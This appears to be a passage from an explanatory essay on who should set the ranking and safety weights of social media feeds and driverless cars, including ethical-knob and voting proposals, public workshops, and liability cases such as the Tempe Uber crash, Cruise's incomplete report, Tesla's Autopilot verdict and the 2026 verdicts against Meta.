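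Measuring added harm also requires a comparison group. TikTok had one when it left about 10 per cent of its users without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. According to an internal review that Martin describes, this group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. This doesn't show that the changes would have saved him. A company can defend withholding a safeguard while it doesn't know whether the safeguard works, but it then needs a rule for ending the trial as soon as it finds out. Companies can also measure some things without withholding a safeguard. In an agreement with American state attorneys general, for example, Meta agreed to regularly evaluate how often teenagers are exposed to potentially harmful experiences.

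The rule about vulnerable users makes the best minimum of the three, because either of the others might allow a feed that suited most people but seriously harmed a few. Above that minimum, users' considered wishes are a better guide than a chronological list, which is more useful as a comparison than as a goal.

### Who decides what is proportionate

Even an agreed benchmark wouldn't settle how much a company must give up to meet it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a feed produces 100,000 harmful runs of sad videos and a million views of supportive videos a day. A mild filter would prevent half of the runs but remove 5 per cent of the supportive views. A strict one would prevent 80 per cent of the runs but remove 40 per cent of the supportive views. The strict filter would prevent 30,000 more runs than the mild one and remove 350,000 more supportive views, so it is better only if preventing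 one run is worth more than about 12 supportive views.

Both filters are effective, and a company could call either one reasonable and proportionate. Critics object that this wording leaves the moral choice to the company, which also profits from the viewing. Dittmer similarly objects that enforcement of the act relies on companies' own reports, so regulators have to prove that a company fell short of standards that nobody set clearly beforehand. She wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet.

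The companies' incentives give some support to this. According to Fortune (2026), Meta staff wrote about regulation in a document shown to the jury in California that "Sometimes we don’t comply and accept a fine". They also wrote that Meta sometimes complies in the most minimal or literal way possible. A loosely worded duty makes minimal compliance easy. The EU's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, might do the same. It would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, and a company could arguably comply by adding one survey question and giving it a tiny weight.

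There are also good reasons not to have the state write the formula. A government that set how many videos about depression people could see might later do the same for videos about a war or a strike. Companies also change their weights far more often than parliaments pass laws. X, for example, changed its penalty for a predicted "not interested" within four months.

The Commission could require TikTok to publish how many similar videos its feed will show in a row, how often the feed exceeds that limit, and how many supportive videos the limit holds back. Outsiders could then dispute the limit, and an auditor could check whether the feed kept to it. This would narrow TikTok's discretion while still letting the company choose the limit.

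## Who should choose the weights

If TikTok published its limit on similar videos, outsiders could argue with the number, but TikTok would still choose it. Users could make such choices instead, or the public could through votes or organised discussions, or a government could by law. One test of each option is whether the people who bear the risk get a say. A cyclist isn't a robotaxi company's customer, and someone insulted in a post may not have an account.

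### Companies

Companies choose most of the weights now, and they know better than anyone else what a weight does. They can try a new weight on a million users, watch what happens and reverse the change the next day. Facebook cut the weight of its angry reaction to zero in stages, and no parliament could have done that as precisely.

The objection to letting companies choose the weights is that they profit from the choice. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) point out in *The Ethical Knob* that market pressure would push carmakers to favour passengers, because passengers decide which car to buy or hire. Similarly, a feed's owner earns more when people watch for longer.

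A bad reputation can cost companies money, and Cruise lost its robotaxi business after one terrible crash. But reputation depends on what people can see, and people are unlikely to notice a car that leaves every cyclist slightly too little room. Cyclists also can't switch to another company, as an unhappy passenger can.

### A knob for each passenger

Contissa and colleagues suggest letting the passenger decide, with an "ethical knob" that sets how the car behaves when it can't avoid harming someone. The simplest version has an altruistic setting that puts other people first, an egoistic one that puts the passengers first, and an impartial one in between. If the passengers aren't in danger, the car minimises deaths whatever the setting.

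The case for the knob is that people disagree about these choices, and human drivers already make them. The law often excuses a driver who saves his own life by harming someone else, but is much less likely to excuse a programmer who made that choice for him in advance. People might also be more willing to ride in a car that followed their own convictions.

Since a real car deals in probabilities, Contissa and colleagues also describe a knob that turns smoothly. The passenger's life gets a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and a third party's life gets 1 − *x*. Suppose the car can swerve, which might kill the passenger, or go straight on, which might kill a pedestrian. It swerves if

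x × p(passenger dies) < (1 − x) × p(pedestrian dies).

The table uses their numbers.

| Passenger's weight | Risk to passenger from swerving | Risk to pedestrian from going straight | The car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 70% | swerves |
| 0.60 | 50% | 70% | goes straight |
| 0.60 | 50% | 90% | swerves |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | goes straight |
| 0.99 | 2% | 100% | goes straight |

In the last row, the car kills a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 2 per cent risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept such extreme settings. They want legislation or the courts to limit how selfish a setting can be, and they expect insurers to charge more for the selfish ones.

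EU law seems to have set that limit already, since its ban on ranking people outside the car below those inside appears to rule out any weight above 0.5. Passengers could then choose only between impartiality and self-sacrifice, and probably few would pick self-sacrifice. Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a poll in which 64 per cent of participants said they would sacrifice even a child to save themselves.

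### How personal settings could endanger everyone

The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that even selfish people should want the state to impose one setting on everybody. They think personal settings create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated.

Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises an example in which one car carries two people and another carries one, and each person is equally likely to be in any of the three seats. If each car protects its own passengers, whichever car gets to choose kills the people in the other one, so on average 1.5 people die. If both cars minimise deaths, one person dies.

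The table extends the example to the case where one person, Johanna, picks a different setting than the other two do. It shows her chance of dying, assuming that each car is equally likely to be the one that chooses and that her setting applies to whichever car she is in.

| | Others minimise deaths | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Johanna protects herself | 17% | 50% |

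Johanna lowers her own risk by about 17 percentage points if she protects herself, whatever the others do. The others can reason in the same way, so everyone chooses the selfish setting and faces a 50 per cent risk instead of 33. No one can fix this alone, because a person who switches back to minimising deaths raises her own risk to 67 per cent. Gogoll and Müller therefore want the government to require every car to minimise harm to everyone affected.

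Pedestrians have even more reason to want such a rule. They have no setting of their own, so they bear the risk from other people's settings without even the partial protection Johanna gets from her selfish one.

Crashes that force this choice are rare, so Johanna's real incentive is tiny. But a knob that also governed ordinary driving would matter every day. In the earlier example of passing a cyclist, the close pass scores better than waiting once the passenger's risk counts about 2.4 times as much as anyone else's, a knob setting of about 0.71. Each passenger would get a marginally safer trip, but the cyclist would face close passes from every car on the street with that setting.

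Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings. He argues that a selfish setting uses other people merely as a means to the passenger's survival. He thinks a mandatory setting does the same to whoever is in the smaller group, and also takes a moral decision away from the individual. He compares the mandatory setting to a lottery in which doctors kill a randomly chosen healthy person and use the organs to save several patients. The lottery would save lives, but everyone would live in fear of it. He concludes that cars should have no rules for choosing one life over another.

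The lottery isn't a very close comparison, because it brings in healthy people who were in no danger, while the people in Johanna's example are already in the crash. It fits much better when a car swerves into someone on the pavement. Giving a car no rule also doesn't prevent it from hitting someone.

### Choosing your own feed

Personal settings are much easier to defend for feeds than for cars, because one user can ask for fewer political posts without changing anyone else's feed. Earlier research summarised in *PILOT* (2025) found that controls can make people more satisfied with a feed and give them a greater sense of agency. Researchers who let people steer the same recommender system found that users adjusted it in very different ways, which suggests that no single set of weights would suit them all.

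But few people seem to use ranking controls. Some users don't know that software ranks their feed, so they have no reason to look for a setting. Good figures for ranking controls are hard to find. The closest are for Take a Break and Quiet Mode, Meta's optional tools for limiting use, each adopted by fewer than one user in ten. If ranking controls did no better, more than nine users in ten would still get the company's weights.

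Third-party ranking, also called middleware, requires less work from users. Outside developers write the rankings, and each user picks one, as people already can on Bluesky. This takes power away from the platform, but most of it goes to the people who can build a feed. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) studied 21 Bluesky feed creators, of whom 16 lived in the United States and only one rated their own expertise below "competent". Such a small sample may not be typical, but most users will always be choosing among weights that someone else has set. They are protected by being able to drop a bad feed in seconds, which is much easier than leaving a platform where their friends are.

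Letting users choose their own weights doesn't help the people whom the posts are about. Suppose 10,000 people in a town freely choose to follow a feed that collects posts mocking a local teacher. Even if the teacher hides the posts from her own feed, her pupils can still see them.

### Letting the public vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned the Moral Machine's answers into a voting system for cars. They used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 choices each. Their method has four steps:

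1. Collect people's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Estimate how much weight each voter gives to each of 23 features, such as the number of people at risk, whether they are passengers, and how many of them are children, athletes or doctors.
3. Average everyone's weights into a single set, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models.
4. When a dilemma comes up, score each outcome with the average weights and pick the highest.

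Different voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, in their model, the outcome with the highest score is an acceptable winner under nearly all the common rules, so the system's designers don't have to make an arbitrary choice among those rules.

But averaging the weights isn't quite the same as counting votes. In an invented example, three voters must choose between sparing two adults and sparing one child, and each gives every adult a weight of 1.

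| | Two adults | One child | Spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | 2 | 1 | the adults |
| Voter B | 2 | 1.5 | the adults |
| Voter C | 2 | 6 | the child |
| Average | 2 | 2.83 | the child |

Two of the three voters would spare the adults, but using the average weights would spare the child because voter C's weight is so large. Such reversals seem to be rare. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the average weights gave the same result as a vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten.

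Those percentages show that the shortcut in step 3 works, but nobody could check whether the system chooses what the voters would have chosen. In a separate test with simulated voters whose weights were known, 30 choices per voter were enough to find the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time. The real voters made about half as many choices each.

The deeper objection is that a vote can turn popular prejudice into a rule. If enough people would rather save an executive than a homeless man, the car learns to do it. Noothigattu and colleagues describe their system's decisions as "credible", and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that a credible decision isn't necessarily an ethical one.

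The people who voted in the Moral Machine also didn't choose which traits it varied; its designers did. They varied the characters' sex and fitness but not their race, and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* notes that leaving race out was itself an ethical choice. It was surely a good one, but if the designers could leave out race because it shouldn't matter, the public needs to know why they kept fitness.

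Noothigattu and colleagues accept that using gender and profession is contentious. They intended the vote only for cases that technical measures and the law had failed to settle, and hoped to add ethical principles over time. That answers much of the objection. In Germany, the law would exclude the personal characteristics, and the vote could still help decide whether a car may hit one person to avoid hitting five, which the law leaves open.

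But visitors to a website are not the people most exposed to the cars. Some of the same researchers came closer to consulting the people affected when they applied the method to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that has to decide where each food donation goes. The voters were a few dozen donors, volunteers, employees and representatives of the organisations that receive the food. The people who eat the food were represented only by those organisations. Many voters answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90 per cent of the time.

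### Discussing it first

A vote records what people think before they have learned much about the question. In a deliberative workshop, a small group receives information and has time to discuss it before giving its views. Britain has held such workshops on driverless cars more than once. In 2018, over 150 people attended three each, according to Traverse's *CAV public acceptability dialogue*.

Six more workshops preceded the draft safety principles of 2026. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that 84 people met in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. The 45 drivers and 39 non-drivers attended separate sessions. They watched a video, questioned experts, sorted driving scenarios, and discussed whether "careful and competent" was a good standard.

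Separating the groups revealed a disagreement. Most participants in the driver sessions thought the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. A panel of only motorists would have missed this, even though the car doesn't protect the people outside it.

The share of participants who called the standard a reasonable benchmark for driverless cars rose from 37.9 per cent before the workshops to 72.6 per cent afterwards. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure. But the organisers had presented the standard as well above average driving, even as a "golden standard", and support depended on that. Some of the rise therefore reflects how they explained the idea.

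DG Cities' *start of new DfT research into public perceptions of automated vehicles* promised that the findings would "directly inform" policy, but they appear to have changed little. Participants described good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics, and the government built its draft around behaviour. But most respondents to an earlier call for evidence had also described it that way, and the driving-test agency already had a behaviour-based framework. The government did not adopt one participant's suggestion of a numerical target, or the higher standard that some wanted. Parliament had fixed the minimum standard in 2024, before the workshops began.

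Platforms have kept even more control over their own consultations. In 2012 Facebook held a vote on changes to its policies, one of which would abolish such votes. The result would bind the company only if 30 per cent of active users, about 300 million people, took part. Fewer than 700,000 voted, nearly nine in ten of them against, and Facebook made the changes anyway. In December 2022 Meta and Stanford University ran an online forum in which more than 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality. The forum gave users a far better chance to think than the vote had, but Meta picked the topic and kept the final decision, and neither consultation was about how to rank a feed.

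### Limits set by law

Participants in the British workshops thought the government, not the industry, should set the safety standard. A legislature can regulate every car at once, which is necessary to resolve Johanna's dilemma, and in elections a pedestrian's vote counts as much as a passenger's.

Legislatures are slow and tend to leave the hardest questions unsettled. Germany took five years to get from appointing its Ethics Commission to passing its act, and Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, writes of the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. Elections also leave out people who bear much of the risk. Children run into roads and scroll through feeds but can't vote, and a user in Nairobi has no vote in EU elections even if the same formula ranks her feed and a European user's.

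Lawmakers can protect these people without choosing every weight. They can forbid companies to weight passengers' risk above anyone else's, and cap the risk a car may impose on any one person. Within those limits, a company could set the remaining weights, provided it had to publish what they imply, such as how many seconds of delay it accepts to avoid a given risk to a cyclist. A panel that includes many cyclists and pedestrians could then compare real manoeuvres, much as the charity's volunteers compared deliveries. The regulator should have to explain publicly any decision to overrule the panel, because otherwise the panel could have as little influence as the British workshops seem to have had.

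For feeds, users should have more of the choice, since they live with most of the results. The law would still have to protect children and give people like the teacher a way to object to a feed they never chose. Because most people never change a setting, the default matters more than the other options, and a panel would do best to focus on it.

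## Who answers for the harm

Cars and feeds will still hurt some people however carefully a society chooses the weights, and somebody has to answer for that. A person deserves moral blame for doing wrong when they could have known better. Legal liability determines who pays or faces punishment, and people are sometimes liable without being to blame. In Germany, for example, the keeper of a car must compensate anyone it injures, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. Someone must also explain what happened and repair the cause, so that the same fault doesn't injure anyone else. A company can meet one of these obligations and neglect another, for instance by paying a victim's family in a private settlement that reveals nothing about the fault.

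### Too little blame, or too much for one person

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that this becomes unfair once machines learn, because the maker can't predict, even in principle, how they will behave. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover some of the harm they do.

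Blame rarely requires a precise prediction of the harm. The owner of a fierce dog can't tell whom it will bite, but still deserves blame for leaving the gate open. A company that trains a planner on human driving can't know which cyclist its cars will hit, but it can know that they will probably hit some, estimate how often, and test how much room they leave cyclists. There would be a real gap in responsibility only if careful testing couldn't have revealed that kind of harm.

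*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) argues that self-driving cars act in collaboration with the people who start, supervise and manage them, not independently, so we should ask which of those people are most responsible. This can be hard to determine in a large company. One engineer may have set a penalty slightly too low, and a manager may have cut a month of testing. Perhaps neither deserves serious blame for a death, although the company does.

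When an automated system fails, blame can also fall too easily on the person nearest to it, even though they had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming them protects the system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of EPIC, a network of ethnographers.

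### The safety operator in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 had a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The table shows what the car's software did in the last seconds before the crash, based on the NTSB's investigation.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
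| 5.2 to 2.7 | switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | recognised that she was in the car's path, and held off braking |
| 0.2 | sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently |
| 0 | the car hit her at about 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, although she was walking across the road. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42, even within the limits Uber had set on its braking. A correct prediction at that point would probably have saved her life.

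Uber had also programmed the car to hold off braking for one second in an emergency, because it was worried about braking hard for false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, though she got no warning during that second. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make a crash less severe.

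If the car had braked at Uber's maximum of 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph (28 km/h). But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and with that limit the car would have hit her at about 35 mph (56 km/h) even if it had started braking immediately. Discarding the record of her movements therefore probably did more harm than the one-second delay.

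NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It lists contributing factors at Uber, including poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether operators were watching the road. The report also cites Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

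Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Her phone had been streaming a television programme, though her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging app on another phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber. Houck notes in *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* that the company had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

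Vasquez deserved some of the blame, because watching the road was her job. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber chose to rely on one person as its main safeguard. The conviction fits Elish's description because only the person in the seat was held criminally responsible. But investigators could trace the failure to particular decisions at Uber, so the case doesn't match what Matthias describes. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's movement history and to brake hard even when it can't prevent a crash. The company also put a second operator back in the car.

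### What Cruise left out

In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. According to Cruise, the car had mistaken the impact for a side collision and was pulling over. Pulling over makes sense after a minor bump because it clears the road, but here it injured her further because the software had not detected that she was under the car.

Cruise and its owner hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators. In the report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the lawyers found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, including some who briefed officials that day. The staff planned to play a video of the whole accident and let it "speak for itself", but in three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

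Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left it out. Cruise supplied the full video the same day but didn't correct the report, even when it filed another one ten days after the crash. Quinn Emanuel thought the company's leaders were fixated on correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision, and called their approach "passive, nontransparent" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The firm found no plan to hide the video, but its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it didn't interview the regulators.

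Cruise's chief executive and other senior managers resigned, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). In November 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* lists the terms as a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement.

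Cruise was fined for its incomplete report to NHTSA, not for the injury. That is a defensible limit for criminal liability, because the engineers may not have foreseen a person trapped under a car, but the staff who briefed NHTSA knew what had happened. Every other Cruise car had the same fault, so the regulator needed the missing fact to decide whether they should stay on the road.

### Tesla's third of the fault

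In a civil case, a jury can divide fault among several parties. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

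In August 2025, a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The jury ordered the company to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims.

Autopilot only assists a driver, so McGee still had to watch the road. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads like that one, used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and made the car brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), written in support of Tesla, objects that these features weren't standard in 2019 and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The brief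 adds that braking for hazards outside the lane would cause false alarms and sometimes rear-end crashes.

The concern about false alarms is reasonable, and Uber shared it, but it doesn't apply to a camera that watches the driver or to a limit on where Autopilot works. Other carmakers' practices in 2019 are relevant evidence, but a whole industry can be careless at once. The harder problem for the victims is showing that McGee would have driven more carefully without Autopilot.

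The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla, which the jury found less to blame than the driver, did nothing to deserve a $200 million punishment. Three state attorneys general want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

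Most lawsuits over Autopilot have ended without a trial. In September 2026, Tesla settled another one about a death (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). A settlement gets money to a family sooner, but the public usually learns much less about what went wrong.

### Naming who answers before a crash

Britain and Germany have tried to decide in advance who is responsible for a driverless car. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which isn't yet fully in force, every self-driving vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity. This company, normally the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. If the vehicle breaks traffic law, regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation.

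The act calls the person in the driver's seat the user-in-charge. While the car drives itself, prosecutors can't charge this person with offences such as speeding or running a red light. The immunity ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed runs out. The user-in-charge stays responsible for matters other than driving, such as insurance. If there is no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

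These rules prevent the most unfair kind of moral crumple zone. A warning 0.2 seconds before impact, like the one in Tempe, couldn't shift the blame to a user who had been reading a book. But the immunity covers only vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. It wouldn't have protected Vasquez, who was testing an unfinished system, or McGee, whose car only assisted him. For cars like McGee's, the act bans marketing that could make drivers think the car drives itself.

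The act would also cover conduct like Cruise's, because it makes giving false or misleading safety information, or withholding safety information, a crime for a company. The penalties are heavier if someone is then killed or seriously injured. A separate act of 2018 covers compensation. The insurer of a self-driving car pays people whom the car injures while driving itself, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to find the mistake in the software first. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

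In Germany, a driverless car has no user who can be blamed for an accident. Its keeper, usually the company running the service, must appoint a technical supervisor, who can switch the car off remotely and approve manoeuvres when it gets stuck. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car all the time. The keeper is liable for injuries even when it is not at fault, up to €10 million per accident, and must have insurance that also covers the supervisor.

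A supervisor who approves a dangerous manoeuvre in a hurry could still become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure they had little control over. German law reduces this risk by requiring the car to check the instruction and stop safely if following it would endanger anyone. Such a check might have helped in Austin in January 2026, when a remote assistant's wrong answer led a Waymo to drive past a school bus, but only if the car's software had recognised the danger.

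### Whose speech a feed is

Feeds harm people partly through users' posts, which gives platforms a defence that carmakers don't have. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of its users' posts. Someone libelled in a letter printed by a newspaper can sue the newspaper, but if the same letter is posted on Facebook, they can generally sue only its author.

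Congress passed Section 230 before social media feeds existed, so courts have had to decide whether its protection for hosting users' posts also covers a platform's own choices. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast the user was travelling. Three young men had died in a high-speed crash, and parents of the victims argued that the filter encouraged speeding. The court ruled that Section 230 didn't block the claim because the claim concerned the product's design, not anything a user had posted.

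Ranking is a harder case because the platform chooses the order but users write the posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court took the view that some ranking is the platform's own expression, which helps platforms challenge laws that regulate how they rank posts.

Weeks later, in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court used the same idea against a platform. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after trying a dangerous challenge from a video that TikTok's feed had recommended to her. The court reasoned that if the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, they couldn't also be someone else's, so Section 230 didn't protect them. It let her mother's lawsuit go ahead without deciding whether TikTok was liable.

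| How a court treats the ranking | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Part of publishing users' posts | probably blocks the lawsuit | may not matter |
| The platform's own speech | doesn't apply | may protect the platform |
| Product design, separate from any post | probably doesn't apply | protection is less certain |

A platform isn't liable just because its ranking counts as speech. TikTok could still argue that the First Amendment protects its recommendations, much as it often protects a magazine when a reader copies something dangerous from its pages. The reasoning in *Anderson* goes further than *Moody*, which left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour count as speech. Unlike *Anderson*, a 2025 decision by another appeals court held that Section 230 blocked a lawsuit over Facebook's ranking.

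The reasoning in *Anderson* could also discourage better rankings. If demoting insults makes a feed more clearly the company's speech than ranking by predicted clicks does, it could also make the company easier to sue. The appeals court didn't distinguish between these two kinds of ranking, but a court that followed *Moody* more closely might.

### Two verdicts against Meta

The lawyers in two big trials of 2026 avoided the problem by attacking the platforms' design. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman, called K.G.M. in court papers, said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Snap and TikTok were also defendants but settled. In March the jury found that Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, had designed their platforms negligently and failed to warn users of the dangers, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction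 Verdict* (2026).

The jury set damages at $6 million, with Meta liable for $4.2 million and Google for $1.8 million. Half was compensatory and half punitive, because the jurors also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud (So, 2026, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*). In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to order a new trial. She rejected the companies' Section 230 defence because that law doesn't address their design choices, and because she had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content (The American Bazaar, 2026). Both companies appealed in July.

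The instruction to set content aside is easy to follow for endless scrolling, which works the same way whatever the posts are about, but much harder to follow for ranking. The same formula may produce forty videos in a row about cooking or forty about despair, and only the content explains why the second series is dangerous. The verdict is therefore a clearer warning about autoplay and notifications than about ranking weights.

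New Mexico's case against Meta covered more, including the sexual exploitation of children. The state accused Meta of deceptive and unfair conduct in designing and running its platforms, and did not base its claims on users' posts, according to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice. In March, a day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law. At $5,000 each, the penalty came to $375 million, less than a fifth of what the state wanted. Meta's shares rose 5 per cent in early after-hours trading, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

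In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, decided without a jury that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community as a whole. He compared them to factories whose effects spread beyond their walls. According to Tech Policy Press, he called them "a significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers. Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treating young people.

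The order also requires Meta to set monthly limits on how long teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram, restrict notifications and tighten controls on how adults contact minors, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M*. These changes apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline, PBS reports. Meta says it will appeal, and the state's attorney general expects the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to News From The States.

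The two New Mexico awards total $942 million, about 0.06 per cent of Meta's value at the time of the first verdict. The sum matters less to the company than the chance that other states will win similar cases. The judge's finding about teenagers goes beyond what field experiments have established. It doesn't contradict them, because the large experiments on ranking recruited adults.

### The EU's new liability rules

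The EU's new Product Liability Directive replaces rules from 1985 for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state has to write it into national law. Injured people have to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect.

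The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs in a car or on a remote server. It also covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which means something like diagnosed depression rather than passing distress. Companies remain responsible for later defects caused by software updates or by what a system learns, as long as the product is under their control.

This suits driverless cars well. Suppose a car tries to pass a cyclist with 90 centimetres of clearance and hits them. Nobody has to identify the engineer who set the weight for clearance, or show that anyone foresaw the crash. If the cyclist has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the car was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the cyclist shows that one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving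 it would be excessively difficult. That should help when the car uses a learned planner, which has no written weight to find.

The court would still have to decide how safely people are entitled to expect a driverless car to pass a cyclist, and the answer may depend on whether it compares the car with an average driver or a careful one. Companies also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Matthias worried about almost exactly this case. Member states may remove the defence, and where they do, the victim gets compensation even if nobody is to blame.

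The directive fits feeds less well. An app is software, so a court could treat the program that ranks videos as a product. But the directive doesn't treat information as a product, and a platform would argue that the videos did the harm. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that wrong health advice didn't make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured.

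A user's lawyers would reply that their complaint is about the repetition, which comes from the software. That argument is good for a run of forty sad videos but weaker for a single video that gave dangerous instructions. A final decision that a feed breaks the Digital Services Act would help the lawyers argue that the feed was unsafe, though it is unclear whether courts will treat the act as a product safety law.

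Proving causation is the bigger obstacle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 in every million teenagers would become ill without using a feed, and that the feed raises this to 1,500. The feed then causes 500 of the 1,500 illnesses, so there is a one-in-three chance that it caused any particular patient's illness. If a court asks whether the feed more likely than not caused that illness, all 1,500 patients could lose unless they had more evidence about their own cases, such as the posts that Molly Russell saved. On statistics alone, a patient could win only if the feed more than doubled the rate of illness.

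The same numbers would be strong evidence for a regulator, or for a state suing on behalf of its whole population. New Mexico didn't have to work out which teenagers would have been well without Instagram, and the treatment fund isn't limited to those who can prove that Instagram made them unwell.
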